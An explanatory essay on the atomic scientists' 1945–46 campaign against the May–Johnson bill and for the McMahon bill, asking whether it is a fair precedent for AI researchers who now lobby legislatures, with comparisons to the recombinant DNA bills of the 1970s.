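# The atomic scientists' lobbying of 1945–46 as a precedent for AI researchers who lobby legislatures

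## Why are AI researchers compared with the atomic scientists and the gene-splicing biologists?

In 1945–46, physicists, chemists and engineers from the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, lobbied to shape the American law on atomic energy. They opposed the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted and which they thought would leave atomic energy under military control. They supported a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon, which promised control by a civilian commission. Congress passed McMahon's bill instead of May–Johnson, after many changes, as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The scientists worked mainly through the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which their local associations formed in autumn 1945 and soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists.

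Biologists lobbied Congress some thirty years after the atomic scientists did. In the early 1970s they had learned to make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, which newspapers called gene splicing. In 1977 and 1978 Congress considered bills to regulate recombinant DNA research. Most of the biologists who lobbied wanted to weaken or stop the bills, and none became law.

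Since 2023, researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind today's AI systems, have testified to legislatures, signed public letters and backed bills on the dangers of AI. People who want legislators to listen to these researchers often cite the atomic scientists as a precedent, and sometimes the biologists. The table lists the three episodes in chronological order. Its dates for the 2026 bills come from WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

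| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1945 | The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 3 October 1945 | Members of Congress introduce the May–Johnson bill |
| Autumn 1945 | Manhattan Project scientists form the Federation |
| 20 December 1945 | McMahon introduces his rival bill |
| 1 August 1946 | President Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act |
| Early 1970s | Biologists develop recombinant DNA techniques |
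| 1976 | The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issue safety guidelines that bind the researchers they fund |
| 1977–78 | Congress considers recombinant DNA bills and passes none |
| 2023 | Machine learning researchers begin to press legislators about the dangers of AI |
| July 2026 | House members introduce the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act |
| September 2026 | A researcher resigns from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, and its chief executive calls for slower development |

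### How a bill moves through Congress

Much of what these scientists did makes sense only if you know that congressional procedure gives a few members great power over any one bill. A member of either chamber, the House of Representatives or the Senate, may introduce a bill, and the chamber's presiding officer then refers it to a committee, a group of members who handle one field such as military affairs or commerce. The choice matters because committees differ in their members and loyalties. A new technology may fit several committees or none, so members may fight over where the bill goes, and a chamber sometimes creates a special committee for the subject. In September 2026, House Democrats were considering one for AI if they won the House in the midterm elections, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

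At a hearing, the committee calls witnesses, who make statements and answer members' questions, usually in public. A hearing doesn't change the bill, but it creates a record, attracts reporters, and shows members who stands on which side. It also takes time, which helps whoever wants delay. Scientists have expertise but few votes and little money, so testifying is their main formal way to influence a bill, and they need someone on the committee to invite them. Testimony also has a small audience. After the Anthropic resignation, Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, said in the Hindustan Times article that most politicians had now "actually heard from a researcher" for the first time. Taken literally, this is an overstatement, since researchers had by then been testifying for three years. But a hearing reaches the members of one committee, while the resignation message reached nearly everyone.

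The committee's chairman, who normally belongs to the majority party, largely decides whether and when the committee takes up a bill, whom it hears and when it votes. He can hold one short hearing on a bill he favours and send it to the full chamber within days. He can also block a bill without arguing against it, by leaving it off the schedule until it lapses at the end of that Congress, at most two years later. A majority of the House can force a bill out of committee, but this seldom happens. In September 2026 Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he hoped to make headway with a bill that Senator Amy Klobuchar was preparing on catastrophic risks from AI. Because of his position, his interest probably mattered more than most of that month's announcements. Timing mattered too, as WLRN noted that the House had one working week left before a break that would last until after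 the elections.

If the committee approves a bill, the full chamber may amend it before voting, and the other chamber does the same. The two chambers often pass different texts, and can then appoint a conference committee, a temporary group of members from both, to negotiate a single version. Each chamber votes on that version without amending it, and if both pass it, the President signs or vetoes it. A campaign can therefore win a clause in one chamber and lose it in conference, or the reverse.

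A bill needs the consent of two committees, two chambers and usually the President, and any of them can stop it, so blocking a law is much easier than passing one. This matters for the comparison because most AI researchers who lobby today want a new law. The May–Johnson bill and the recombinant DNA bills died, as most bills do whether or not scientists take an interest. The McMahon bill is the only one of these federal bills that scientists campaigned for and that passed.

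### Who draws the comparison, and for what purpose

People with opposite aims compare AI with the bomb. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in War on the Rocks, Rebecca Gibbons writes that analysts have likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and dozens of other things, but that the comparison with nuclear weapons has won out. Some of her examples come from officials who want to develop AI faster. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the current race "Manhattan Project 2". People who cite the scientists' lobbying after the original project use the same history to argue for restraint.

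In *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* (The Atlantic, 2023), John Mark Hansen urges today's pioneers in AI and genetic engineering to follow the example of the scientists at Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, where the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction took place in December 1942. He draws three lessons from them: nobody can take back scientific knowledge, society can still regulate its effects, and civilians should make the major decisions about a new technology in an open democratic process. Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, also compares AI researchers who raise alarms with the Manhattan Project scientists, but stresses that the earlier group felt "impotent" to impose limits on what they had made.

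Writers who draw the comparison disagree about whether the atomic scientists succeeded. A member of Congress, arguing for AI legislation in Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*, says that the United States ignored the warnings of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* credits the Federation of American Scientists with "some initial success" among lawmakers and then describes a campaign of intimidation against its members. Some accounts treat the scientists' success as an example for AI researchers to follow, while others treat their defeat as a mistake that legislators should not repeat. Both views can be partly right, because the scientists asked for more than one thing. By the Federation's own account, it sought legislation to secure civilian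 control and promote international cooperation. The scientists therefore appear successful to writers thinking of the Atomic Energy Act, but not to those thinking of the arms race.

By the autumn of 2026 the comparison was common. Richard Kreitner observed in The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* that many people were likening AI companies' warnings to those of the 1940s, when leading scientists called for international control of the bomb. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared himself with Leo Szilard, the Manhattan Project physicist who became one of its best-known dissenters, according to a Foreign Affairs essay that appeared in Russian as Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists held a meeting with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, partly to discuss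 how the lessons of the nuclear age apply to AI. The Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises the meeting.

Writers compare AI researchers with the biologists less often than with the atomic scientists. A commentary in Fortune (2024) cited DNA research, nuclear energy and the internet as fields in which scientists had inspired the right guardrails, and offered them as a guide for AI.

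Some people who look to nuclear history for help with AI prefer a model other than the atomic scientists. Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, favors the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, a mass campaign that asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, thinks the freeze is a poor model and repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that it was an idea of "unmatched strategic vacuity". The freeze movement drew its strength from large numbers of ordinary citizens, which a few thousand specialists cannot do.

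Scholars use the nuclear comparison in a more guarded way. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 pieces, found through academic databases and web searches, that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some writers borrow concepts. One group adapts mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side attacks because both would perish, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals hold back from a bid for dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. Other writers look for warnings. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to place atomic energy under a world authority, failed, and some conclude that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Others use the analogy to widen the range of proposals that people will discuss. They argue that if the physicist Niels Bohr could propose international control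 to Churchill and Roosevelt, a similarly ambitious scheme for AI is at least worth a hearing.

Hatz's main argument is that none of these uses requires AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike, and for the uses she lists this seems correct. A warning can even depend on the differences. But a writer who tells AI researchers to do what the atomic scientists did is predicting that similar action will bring a similar result, and that prediction does depend on similarity, at least in whatever produced the result the first time. Hatz's review offers little help in judging the prediction because it doesn't cover the scientists' campaign in Congress. Its historical studies deal with Szilard's attempts before 1945 to keep fission research secret and with the failure of the Baruch Plan, and its part on domestic regulation deals with nuclear power stations, accident liability and the reporting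 of incidents.

### When a past campaign is a guide

A past campaign is a useful guide to a present one only if the conditions that produced its result exist today. To judge this, readers need to know what the scientists in each past campaign asked for and what caused the outcome.

Most appeals to the atomic scientists do not address why the bill they opposed failed, and its failure alone does not show the cause. It may have failed because legislators did not understand the technology and only the scientists could explain it to them. In that case, AI researchers could hope for similar influence to the extent that legislators depend on them, and less where companies can supply experts who say the opposite. If the bill instead failed because two committees fought over which should handle it, the scientists' efforts would have mattered little, and a campaigner today would do better to study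 committees than to collect signatures.

The same test applies to the objections. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, a column of October 2026, rejects the comparison on the single ground that the government started and oversaw the bomb project, whereas private firms started, paid for and run the development of AI. That is true, but it weakens the precedent only if government ownership helped the scientists get their way. It may well have, for instance by leaving them without a commercial stake in the law. Other differences, such as that between uranium and software, may greatly affect what a law can enforce but have little effect on whether scientists can persuade a committee.

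Causes are hard to establish from so few cases. Hatz repeats two cautions from the works she reviewed, that history offers no direct counterfactuals and that the early nuclear age is a sample of one. But some comparisons are possible. The scientists who got a civilian commission from Congress failed in the same years to get international control, so their prestige and skill alone cannot have been enough to get whatever they asked for. The biologists offer another comparison, because they worked in a different science, lobbied a different Congress and mostly asked for the opposite.

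Even a sound account of causes would address only some of the lessons people draw from these episodes. Commentators tend to run together the claims that scientists should lobby, that lobbying works, and that the resulting law does good. Hansen makes all three within a few paragraphs. He says that people who bring revolutionary advances into the world have a moral responsibility to help with the dangers, and that the atomic scientists "marshaled support" for the Atomic Energy Act, which passed. He also says that the regime they fostered has helped prevent any further use of nuclear weapons in war. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a reader can accept any one and reject the others.

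A record of wins and losses cannot settle whether scientists should lobby, because that is a moral question. How much the record matters depends on where the duty to lobby comes from. Hansen derives it from scientists' expertise and from their having made the thing, so a scientist who knows of a danger should say so even if Congress will not listen. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, a December 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, derives the duty from scientists' "considerable influence and agency", so evidence that they had little influence would weaken it. The case for listening to insiders can also be made without the 1940s precedent. Carson (2026), in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, urges Congress to act on warnings from AI researchers and executives because of what they know about their own companies, and does not appeal to the atomic scientists.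 Whether a legislator should believe such a warning is a separate question. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, suspects that some of the well-funded people who tell apocalyptic stories about AI want the money and job security that the arms race brought to an earlier generation. He concedes that independent scientists like himself, who ask for paid outside evaluation, are making a financial argument too.

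Scientists supported a bill and it passed, but that doesn't show that their lobbying caused it to pass, since other people wanted civilian control too.

Hansen's claim is hardest to support on whether the law did good after 1946. The Act settled who would control atomic energy inside the United States. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 has other possible explanations, including deterrence, and a domestic statute may well have had little to do with it. The Act also had effects its supporters might not have chosen. Issues in Science and Technology notes that the government monopoly on fissionable materials shut private companies out of nuclear power. Congress passed no statute on recombinant DNA. Most of the biologists who lobbied would have called that a success, and whether the public should agree depends on how well the NIH guidelines worked without one.

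## How did the atomic scientists stop the May–Johnson bill?

The May–Johnson bill looked likely to pass quickly when it arrived in Congress on 3 October 1945. President Truman urged Congress to adopt it that day. One of its sponsors, Representative Andrew May of Kentucky, chaired the House committee that would hold the hearings. The best-known scientists of the Manhattan Project either backed the bill or kept quiet. But Truman abandoned it before the end of November, and on 20 December Senator McMahon introduced the bill that eventually replaced it. The scientists who fought hardest against May–Johnson were mostly about thirty and little known in Washington.

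### What the bill contained

The bill grew out of the work of the Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up in May 1945 to advise Truman on the bomb and on the laws that should follow it. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Kenneth Royall, a general in the War Department, and William Marbury, a private attorney whom the department consulted, drafted the text. Both attended the committee's meeting of 19 July as guests. The notes of that meeting (Interim Committee, 1945) list four members present, three of them science administrators: Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, James Conant, the president of Harvard, and Karl Compton, the president of MIT. The museum's description of the committee as largely military is therefore misleading. EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission Is Established* traces the earliest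 draft to Bush's office, before the War Department's lawyers changed it. The only scientists who helped to shape the bill, then, were those who had spent the war managing research for the government.

*The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) describes the bill's terms, drawing mostly on Alice Kimball Smith's *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), the standard history of the scientists' movement. A part-time commission, headed by a full-time administrator and deputy administrator, would have controlled atomic energy. The President would have made the appointments with the Senate's consent and could have removed appointees in the "national interest". The bill neither required nor barred military officers in the two full-time posts. Scientists in Chicago feared that an Army man would become administrator and a Navy man deputy, and that the part-time commissioners, busy with other jobs, would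 leave most decisions to those two.

The bill would have given the commission custody of ores, plants, stocks, processes, patents and technical information, although the government would not have had to own the materials or the plants. The commission would also have had full power over any research that involved splitting or transmuting atoms, on any scale, even a physicist's work with a small apparatus in a university basement. The drafters told the commission to encourage research in universities and hospitals, but scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and other laboratories pointed out that nothing in the bill would make the commission follow such instructions.

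By most accounts, a physicist who broke the bill's security rules by talking too freely to a colleague would have risked ten years in prison, but sources disagree on the exact penalties. Garisto (2021), in *December 1945*, gives up to ten years and a $10,000 fine. Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill* and Drueding both give ten years and a $100,000 fine, and Drueding adds a heavier penalty of thirty years and $300,000 for passing on information with intent to harm the United States. The National WWII Museum gives a $100,000 fine or five years in prison.

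Drueding thinks the scientists were bothered less by all this than by what the drafters had left out. Since August they had been discussing how to avoid an arms race, but the bill made no allowance for a later international agreement and contained little about peaceful uses. Howard Curtis, a physicist at Oak Ridge, said that a scientist in another country would conclude that the Americans were "getting ready to bomb us in a big way".

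"Military control" therefore overstated the bill's terms, and Drueding concludes that the bill was not an overt grab for power. The fear was still reasonable, because the bill left the choice of administrator open and the department that wrote it ran the Army. Military control was also by far the easiest of the scientists' objections to explain to a member of Congress, which probably helped.

### How the scientists' silence broke

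For two months after Hiroshima, the scientists' new associations said almost nothing in public. The physicist Leo Szilard wrote in The Nation that December that the War Department had asked them "to exercise the greatest possible reserve". Drueding attributes the request to General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, and thinks it probably reached the scientists through laboratory leaders such as J. Robert Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, Karl's brother, who had led the Chicago work. The silence thus depended on the scientists trusting their leaders to look after the legislation.

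May gave the bill one day of hearings, on 9 October. Secretary of War Robert Patterson, Groves, Bush and Conant testified in its favour. At about the same time, Szilard brought copies of the bill to the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. The Atomic Scientists of Chicago, the association that staff there had formed, met that evening to discuss it. Herbert Anderson, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, wrote afterwards to William Higinbotham, who chaired the Los Alamos association, that the leaders had "enjoined us to have faith in them and not influence this legislation", and that his confidence in them was shaken. He guessed that they "were duped" and had never seen the bill. According to a rumour, Groves had described it to them aloud and left out the possibility of military control. Nobody has substantiated the rumour, though Drueding finds it consistent with how the leaders behaved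 in the following weeks.

Those leaders were Oppenheimer, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, the four members of the Scientific Panel that advised the Interim Committee. On 11 October, all but Compton signed a telegram for public release that described the bill as "the fruits of well-informed and experienced consideration". They meant to quiet the argument until the panel could meet the following week, but many of the scientists, who were drafting their own objections, took the telegram as an insult. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some even talked of breaking the Army's security regulations to force a showdown.

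In Washington, the scientists first objected to the hearing, which had lasted a single day. Szilard, the Nobel laureate chemist Harold Urey and the physicist Edward Condon called it a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". Szilard and others met a caucus of representatives, and by 15 October several scientists were working out of the Wardman Park Hotel. Helen Gahagan Douglas, a Democratic representative from California, argued that Americans "must know more before their representatives act". Starting with the hearing was shrewd, because a member with no opinion about fission could agree that one day was too short for such a bill without committing himself to anything further.

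May gave way and held a second day of hearings on 18 October. The House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic energy* (1945), the printed record of both days, is only 141 pages long. Szilard and Anderson testified that the bill was too strict and would keep young scientists out of the field. Szilard also presented a petition from the Chicago and Oak Ridge associations, who wrote that the commission would be "virtually immune from outside criticism" because its own security rules could hide the decisions that deserved it. This was probably the best argument of the day, since a legislator could see its force without caring about physicists' working conditions. Compton, who had refused to sign the telegram, also criticised the security provisions and regretted that the bill had so little about the benefits of atomic energy.

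### Building the Federation

The Army had unintentionally made it much easier for the scientists to organise. As Garisto points out, it had gathered researchers from across the country into a few large laboratories, where they came to know each other and to resent the same rules. When the bill appeared, scientists in Chicago sent telegrams to Los Alamos, and those at Oak Ridge telephoned New York. Some scientists had also learned to organise before the war. The American Association of Scientific Workers, which opened its first chapter in Boston in 1938, was close to a trade union, though it splintered as war approached.

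The sites started from different positions. At Chicago and at Oak Ridge's Clinton Laboratories, the Army had strictly limited researchers to discussing their own part of the work, and they came out of the war convinced that military control would be bad for science in every way. Oppenheimer had insisted on open discussion inside Los Alamos, so scientists there had fewer grievances and more loyalty to him. He assured them that the panel was improving the bill and that public opposition would do harm. On 16 October Higinbotham told the Chicago group that Los Alamos was debating the bill hard, with "no unanimity of opinion here yet". Within two weeks, however, the four main sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington.

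By 31 October scientists from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had gathered there to found the Federation. Its members were junior. Of the 23 delegates at its Washington office in November, only six were thirty-five or older, and most of the others were around thirty. Urey gave it some prestige, as did Condon, who had briefly been assistant director of Los Alamos in 1943. But the men who already advised the government stayed out. Drueding takes their absence as the best clue that the Federation was a movement of working scientists who had no other way to be heard.

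*Atomic Power* (1945), a cable from New York printed in New Zealand's Wanganui Chronicle, reported on 8 November that more than 90 per cent of 1,300 scientific workers had formed the Federation. The Manhattan Project had employed more than 100,000 people, so the 1,300 can only have been scientific staff, and perhaps only those at certain sites. The aims listed in the cable are mostly study and public education. The spokesman claimed unanimity for the view that other nations would soon learn to make the bomb, but the cable contains no such claim about the May–Johnson bill, so a scientist could have joined without opposing it. Drueding finds the membership of the site associations hard to estimate, and the only number she gives is for a petition from Clinton Laboratories, which had more than a hundred signatures. Even so, no rival organisation of Manhattan Project scientists was campaigning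 for the bill, so the Federation had little trouble presenting itself as their representative.

The Federation had very little money. The National WWII Museum describes a small office with one secretary. The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which raised funds for the movement under Albert Einstein, started only in 1946, after this fight was over. But the Federation's people were willing to work long hours. TIME described Higinbotham, 35, working 70 hours a week while his colleague John Simpson, 29, was in London trying to organise a world federation of scientists. Older colleagues watched the two with "pessimistic sympathy".

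Much of that work was explaining the issue to politicians and the press. Scientists at the sites agreed that their representatives should meet senators three times a week to tell them "just what is at stake". Scientists came and went from Washington, dined with politicians and talked to reporters. TIME noted that Urey used the attention to call for a worldwide ban on making atomic weapons, which went far beyond the bill. The campaign's slogan, "No secret; no defense; world control!", did not mention civilian control. Many of these scientists cared about the bill mainly because they thought a militaristic domestic law would spoil the chance of an international agreement.

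The scientists also needed help with matters they knew little about, so the Chicago association turned to Edward Levi, a law professor at the University of Chicago. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016), Levi argued that the government could not support a bill that amounted to a judgement on how best to carry out research. His argument let the scientists express in legal and constitutional terms a complaint that otherwise sounded like professional self-interest.

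Lay organisations brought the scientists many more supporters. The National WWII Museum lists the League of Women Voters, the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large labour federation, among the groups that backed civilian control. Unlike the scientists, these groups had members in every congressional district. The museum does not date their support, and some of it probably came only in 1946, during the fight over McMahon's bill.

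In a 1968 study quoted by Garisto, Donald Strickland called the scientists' campaign "the first large confrontation of scientists and politicians in American history".

### Why the wartime leaders accepted the bill

Bush and Conant, who had sat on the committee that prepared the bill, joined Groves in defending it to the House. They said the commission needed its sweeping powers because only government control could prevent misuse of atomic energy. Bush added that in a "nationalistic world" every country would try to catch up, so the United States had to be strong. The younger scientists who criticized him started from nearly the same premise, that other countries would get the bomb soon, but they concluded that secrecy was pointless and an agreement urgent.

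Oppenheimer supported the bill because he wanted a law quickly. On 18 October he asked the committee to pass it, with an amendment to keep the commission from holding up research. Physicists could then get back to work, he argued, and the government would have a basis for international negotiations. He had a point about research, because stopping the bill prolonged the uncertainty that was holding it back. Months later, TIME reported that American atomic science was still stagnant because scientists would not know which subjects they could safely work on until Congress decided. Joseph Kennedy, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, said that the Army had forbidden anything "connected with the bomb", but according to TIME, it had not yet told anyone which subjects that covered.

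Oppenheimer was less convincing on the bill's contents. He told another congressional committee that week that he did not know much about it, but that "you could do almost anything under that bill". He meant this partly as a recommendation, since a wise commission would have almost complete freedom. The scientists at Chicago objected to exactly that freedom. Oppenheimer had worked closely for years with the kind of people who would get the posts, and broad powers were an advantage if you trusted them, but most of the younger scientists had known the Army only as the source of rules.

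Fermi and Lawrence signed the telegram, and Atomic Archive records that the three signatories accepted the bill with some misgivings. Fermi's were probably serious. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, citing the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, quotes his warning that "unless research is free and outside of control" the United States would lose its scientific lead. That warning is hard to reconcile with support for a bill that gave a commission full power over fission research. Perhaps he had not read the bill closely when he signed the telegram, as Anderson suspected, or he may have thought a bad law soon was better than a good one much later.

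Compton's position shows that the split was about more than the bill. He agreed with several of the younger scientists' objections but disliked their campaign. In early October he complained privately to his brother that "some of our scientific boys" had confused matters by airing their views with congressmen. He thought that scientists who spoke publicly on political aspects of the bill should make clear that they did so as citizens. Drueding replies that Compton and his colleagues on the panel were also giving political advice, and saw nothing wrong with it because the government had invited them. That seems right, but Compton had some reason to worry. Smith, who found Compton's line between science and politics hard to apply, also thought that the public could lose respect for science if "scientific facts" led different scientists to contrary conclusions. Scientists were disagreeing in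 this way before Congress on 18 October.

Firmer support from the leaders might have saved the bill, because Patterson and Groves could have answered the protests by pointing to the scientists who had directed the bomb's development. But by the end of 18 October, one of the four panel members had publicly criticised the bill, and the most famous member had admitted to knowing little about it.

### Why the bill failed

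The scientists' protests led the House Military Affairs Committee to revise the May–Johnson bill but not to abandon it. TIME reported that the committee, flooded with protests, began overhauling the bill. It then sent a revised version, H.R. 4566, to the full House, and the catalogue entry for the committee's *Atomic energy act of 1945* (1945) shows that some members attached a dissent. May still had his majority after two days of testimony and weeks of lobbying. Some version of the bill would have gone forward if the outcome had depended on his committee alone, but the full House never voted on it.

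Senators were already competing to handle atomic energy before the Federation existed, and the bill got caught in that contest. The Evening Post's *Use of Atomic Energy* (1945), a report from Washington dated 7 September, describes a motion by Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, for a joint committee of six senators and six representatives on the bomb. It also mentions a first bill from McMahon, which would have put atomic energy under federal control and banned private exploitation. When May–Johnson appeared almost a month later, Vandenberg held it up through what Atomic Archive calls a parliamentary manoeuvre. He already wanted a different committee to handle the matter, so he had reason to object without any persuasion from physicists.

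Vandenberg's attempt to create a joint committee failed. Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill* recounts how McMahon persuaded the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy, which he chaired from 22 October. This was probably the most damaging event for May–Johnson in Congress. Without a special committee, the Senate would most naturally have sent the bill to its Military Affairs Committee. Instead, the committee responsible for atomic energy was chaired by an ambitious first-term senator who had his own bill in mind. Edwin Johnson, the Senate sponsor of May–Johnson, was a member of the new committee, but so was Vandenberg. The published record of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) lists both among the nine senators present on 28 November.

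McMahon gave the scientists the audience that May had tried to deny them. Condon became the adviser to McMahon's committee, whose members spent much of November and December learning physics. On 10 December Szilard told them that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. According to Leviero's *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, he explained that American scientists could not put "2 and 2" together, whereas British scientists, who could talk freely, had supplied a vital conclusion in 1941. When Johnson asked about the delay, Szilard guessed that the bomb could have been ready in the spring of 1944. Nobody could check this, and Szilard had resented the rules for years, but his testimony was clever because it made secrecy look like a threat to national defence. McMahon told an Army captain in the room to get Groves a transcript in case he wished to reply. But Truman had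 already dropped May–Johnson, so these hearings helped McMahon's bill more than they hurt May's.

Truman's change of mind is the hardest part to explain. John Snyder, who directed the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, told him that the bill did too little for research into peaceful uses and that a good bill would rest on scientific expertise. Officials close to Truman may also have objected to the procedure. The National WWII Museum says that the War Department sent its draft to Congress without approval from the Bureau of the Budget, which normally reviewed such proposals, or from any other agency. Atomic Archive says that the affected agencies had approved it. If the museum is right, these officials had a reason to resist the bill that had nothing to do with the Federation. But Snyder's objections to the bill's substance are so close to the scientists' own that it would be odd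 to count them as a separate cause.

The museum also says that Truman's withdrawal prompted the Senate to set up the special committee. The dates make this doubtful. McMahon became chairman only four days after the second House hearing, and Garisto dates the withdrawal only to before the end of November. It seems more likely that Truman gave up on a bill that was already stuck in the Senate, when he had little to lose by abandoning it.

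Later writers mostly rely on three works for this story, each written from a different perspective. Miller (1948), in *A Law Is Passed*, wrote as a participant. The National WWII Museum quotes his verdict that the scientists became "a major political factor in the formulation of atomic energy legislation", and he contrasted their energy with "Congressional fear and uncertainty". AIP's catalogue of the *Byron S. Miller papers, 1941-1946* describes him as a lawyer and public official, lists drafts of the legislation among his papers, and links him to the office that Snyder ran. He was plainly on the scientists' side, but an official in his position had good reason to remember the part that officials played, so his willingness to credit the scientists is some evidence of their influence.

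Smith worked from the scientists' own correspondence and followed the campaign almost day by day. She is kinder to the wartime leaders than many of their juniors were. She calls Oppenheimer "a very helpful elder statesman" to the movement. Drueding rejects that description, citing the telegram and Oppenheimer's repeated attempts to quiet Los Alamos. Hewlett and Anderson (1962) wrote *The New World, 1939-1946* as the official history for the Atomic Energy Commission, which the 1946 Act created. The President and the Bomb's *Hewlett and Anderson 1962* notes that they had access to classified files but that commission officials could change the text, and recommends treating it as a "first draft". The two histories seem to agree fairly closely on why the bill failed. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* cites both for the account that Congress, and eventually Truman, rejected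 the bill because it gave the military too much power, an argument the scientists had pushed especially hard.

If the scientists had stayed silent, Vandenberg would still have delayed the bill and McMahon would still have wanted his committee. But with Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence in favour and no scientist publicly against, senators would have had little reason to reject the substance of a bill the President supported. Snyder would also have had a weaker case to put to the President. An amended version of the bill would probably have passed in the winter of 1945–46. It is harder to guess what would have happened if the scientists had protested but the Senate had sent the bill to its Military Affairs Committee. The House committee had approved the bill after hearing the same objections from the same people.

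## What did the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 give the scientists, and what did it cost them?

The law that President Truman signed on 1 August 1946 put atomic energy under a commission of five civilians, as the Federation had wanted. It also made most knowledge of atomic weapons secret by default and let courts impose the death penalty on anyone who passed that knowledge on with intent to harm the United States. Congress added both secrecy provisions to McMahon's original bill between February and July 1946.

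### The two bills and the Act compared

The May–Johnson column below draws on Drueding and the National WWII Museum, and its comparison on secrecy comes from the historian Wellerstein's *Liminal 1946* (2013). Most of the McMahon column comes from a study by Richard Hewlett, then chief historian of the Department of Energy, which is the appendix to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The last column comes from the statute, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

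| | May–Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill as introduced, December 1945 | Act as signed, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs | A part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy; the President may remove them in the "national interest" | Five full-time commissioners | Five full-time commissioners; the President may remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance |
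| The military's role | Officers may hold the two full-time posts, at least in some circumstances | No provision for serving officers to join the commission | A Military Liaison Committee may contest decisions on military applications; an officer heads the division for weapons |
| Ownership of materials | The commission has custody of ores, plants and stocks, but the government need not own them | No private ownership of fissionable material or of facilities that use it | The commission owns all fissionable material and nearly all plants that make it, and licenses transfers of mined uranium and thorium |
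| Freedom of research | The commission has full power over any research that splits or transmutes atoms | The commission fosters private research "on a truly independent basis" | The commission must assist private research and supply material for it, and may inspect the work |
| Control of information | The commission writes its own security rules, as the Army and Navy do | Basic science is free; the commission may restrict related technical information | Restricted Data is secret unless the commission releases it |
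| Penalties for disclosure | By most accounts up to ten years, or thirty with intent to harm the United States | Those of the Espionage Act | Up to ten years with reason to believe that the data will harm the United States or help another country; up to twenty with intent to do either; life or death, if the jury recommends it, with intent to harm the United States |

The government monopoly was in McMahon's bill from the start, not added later as a concession to opponents. His first text banned private ownership of fissionable material (the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction) and gave the related patents to the commission, with compensation for inventors. The scientists supported this bill, although it restricted private property more than the one they fought.

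The Act allowed the death penalty and May–Johnson did not, so the usual claim that the Act's penalties were harsher is true of the maximum. The two were closer for a physicist who merely talked too much. Under May–Johnson, he risked prison just by breaking the security rules. Under the Act, a prosecutor had to show at least that the physicist had reason to believe the data would injure the United States or help another country, and only the Attorney General could order the prosecution. The Act's fines were also much lower than the ones Drueding gives for May–Johnson. But the Act may have given him little protection in practice. A law review article that the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted in the same volume argues that "reason to believe" is very easy to prove, because another country may gain an advantage just from confirming what it already knew.

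### Who drafted McMahon's bill

Accounts of the Act differ on who wrote the original bill. Some credit the Senate Military Affairs Committee. *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*, a short history from the Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge, credits McMahon. Others credit James Newman and Byron Miller, two lawyers in the executive branch, and the evidence favours this view.

Miller was born in 1915, took a law degree at the University of Chicago and worked in John Snyder's wartime mobilisation office, according to the biographical note in *Byron S. Miller Papers 1941-1946*, an entry in the online archival catalogue SNAC. His papers include drafts of the legislation. Newman worked in the same office, and the two later wrote a book together, which Kalven (1948) discussed in Chicago's law review in *Review of The Control of Atomic Energy*. *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his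 atomic energy competition*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, ranks Miller among the people most responsible for writing the law and getting it passed. None of this proves who wrote which clause. McMahon was the law's author only in the sense that he sponsored it, and the Senate Military Affairs Committee is a much less likely author than Miller and Newman. Edwin Johnson, the Senate sponsor of May–Johnson, was a senior member of that committee, and McMahon's special committee had just taken the subject away from it.

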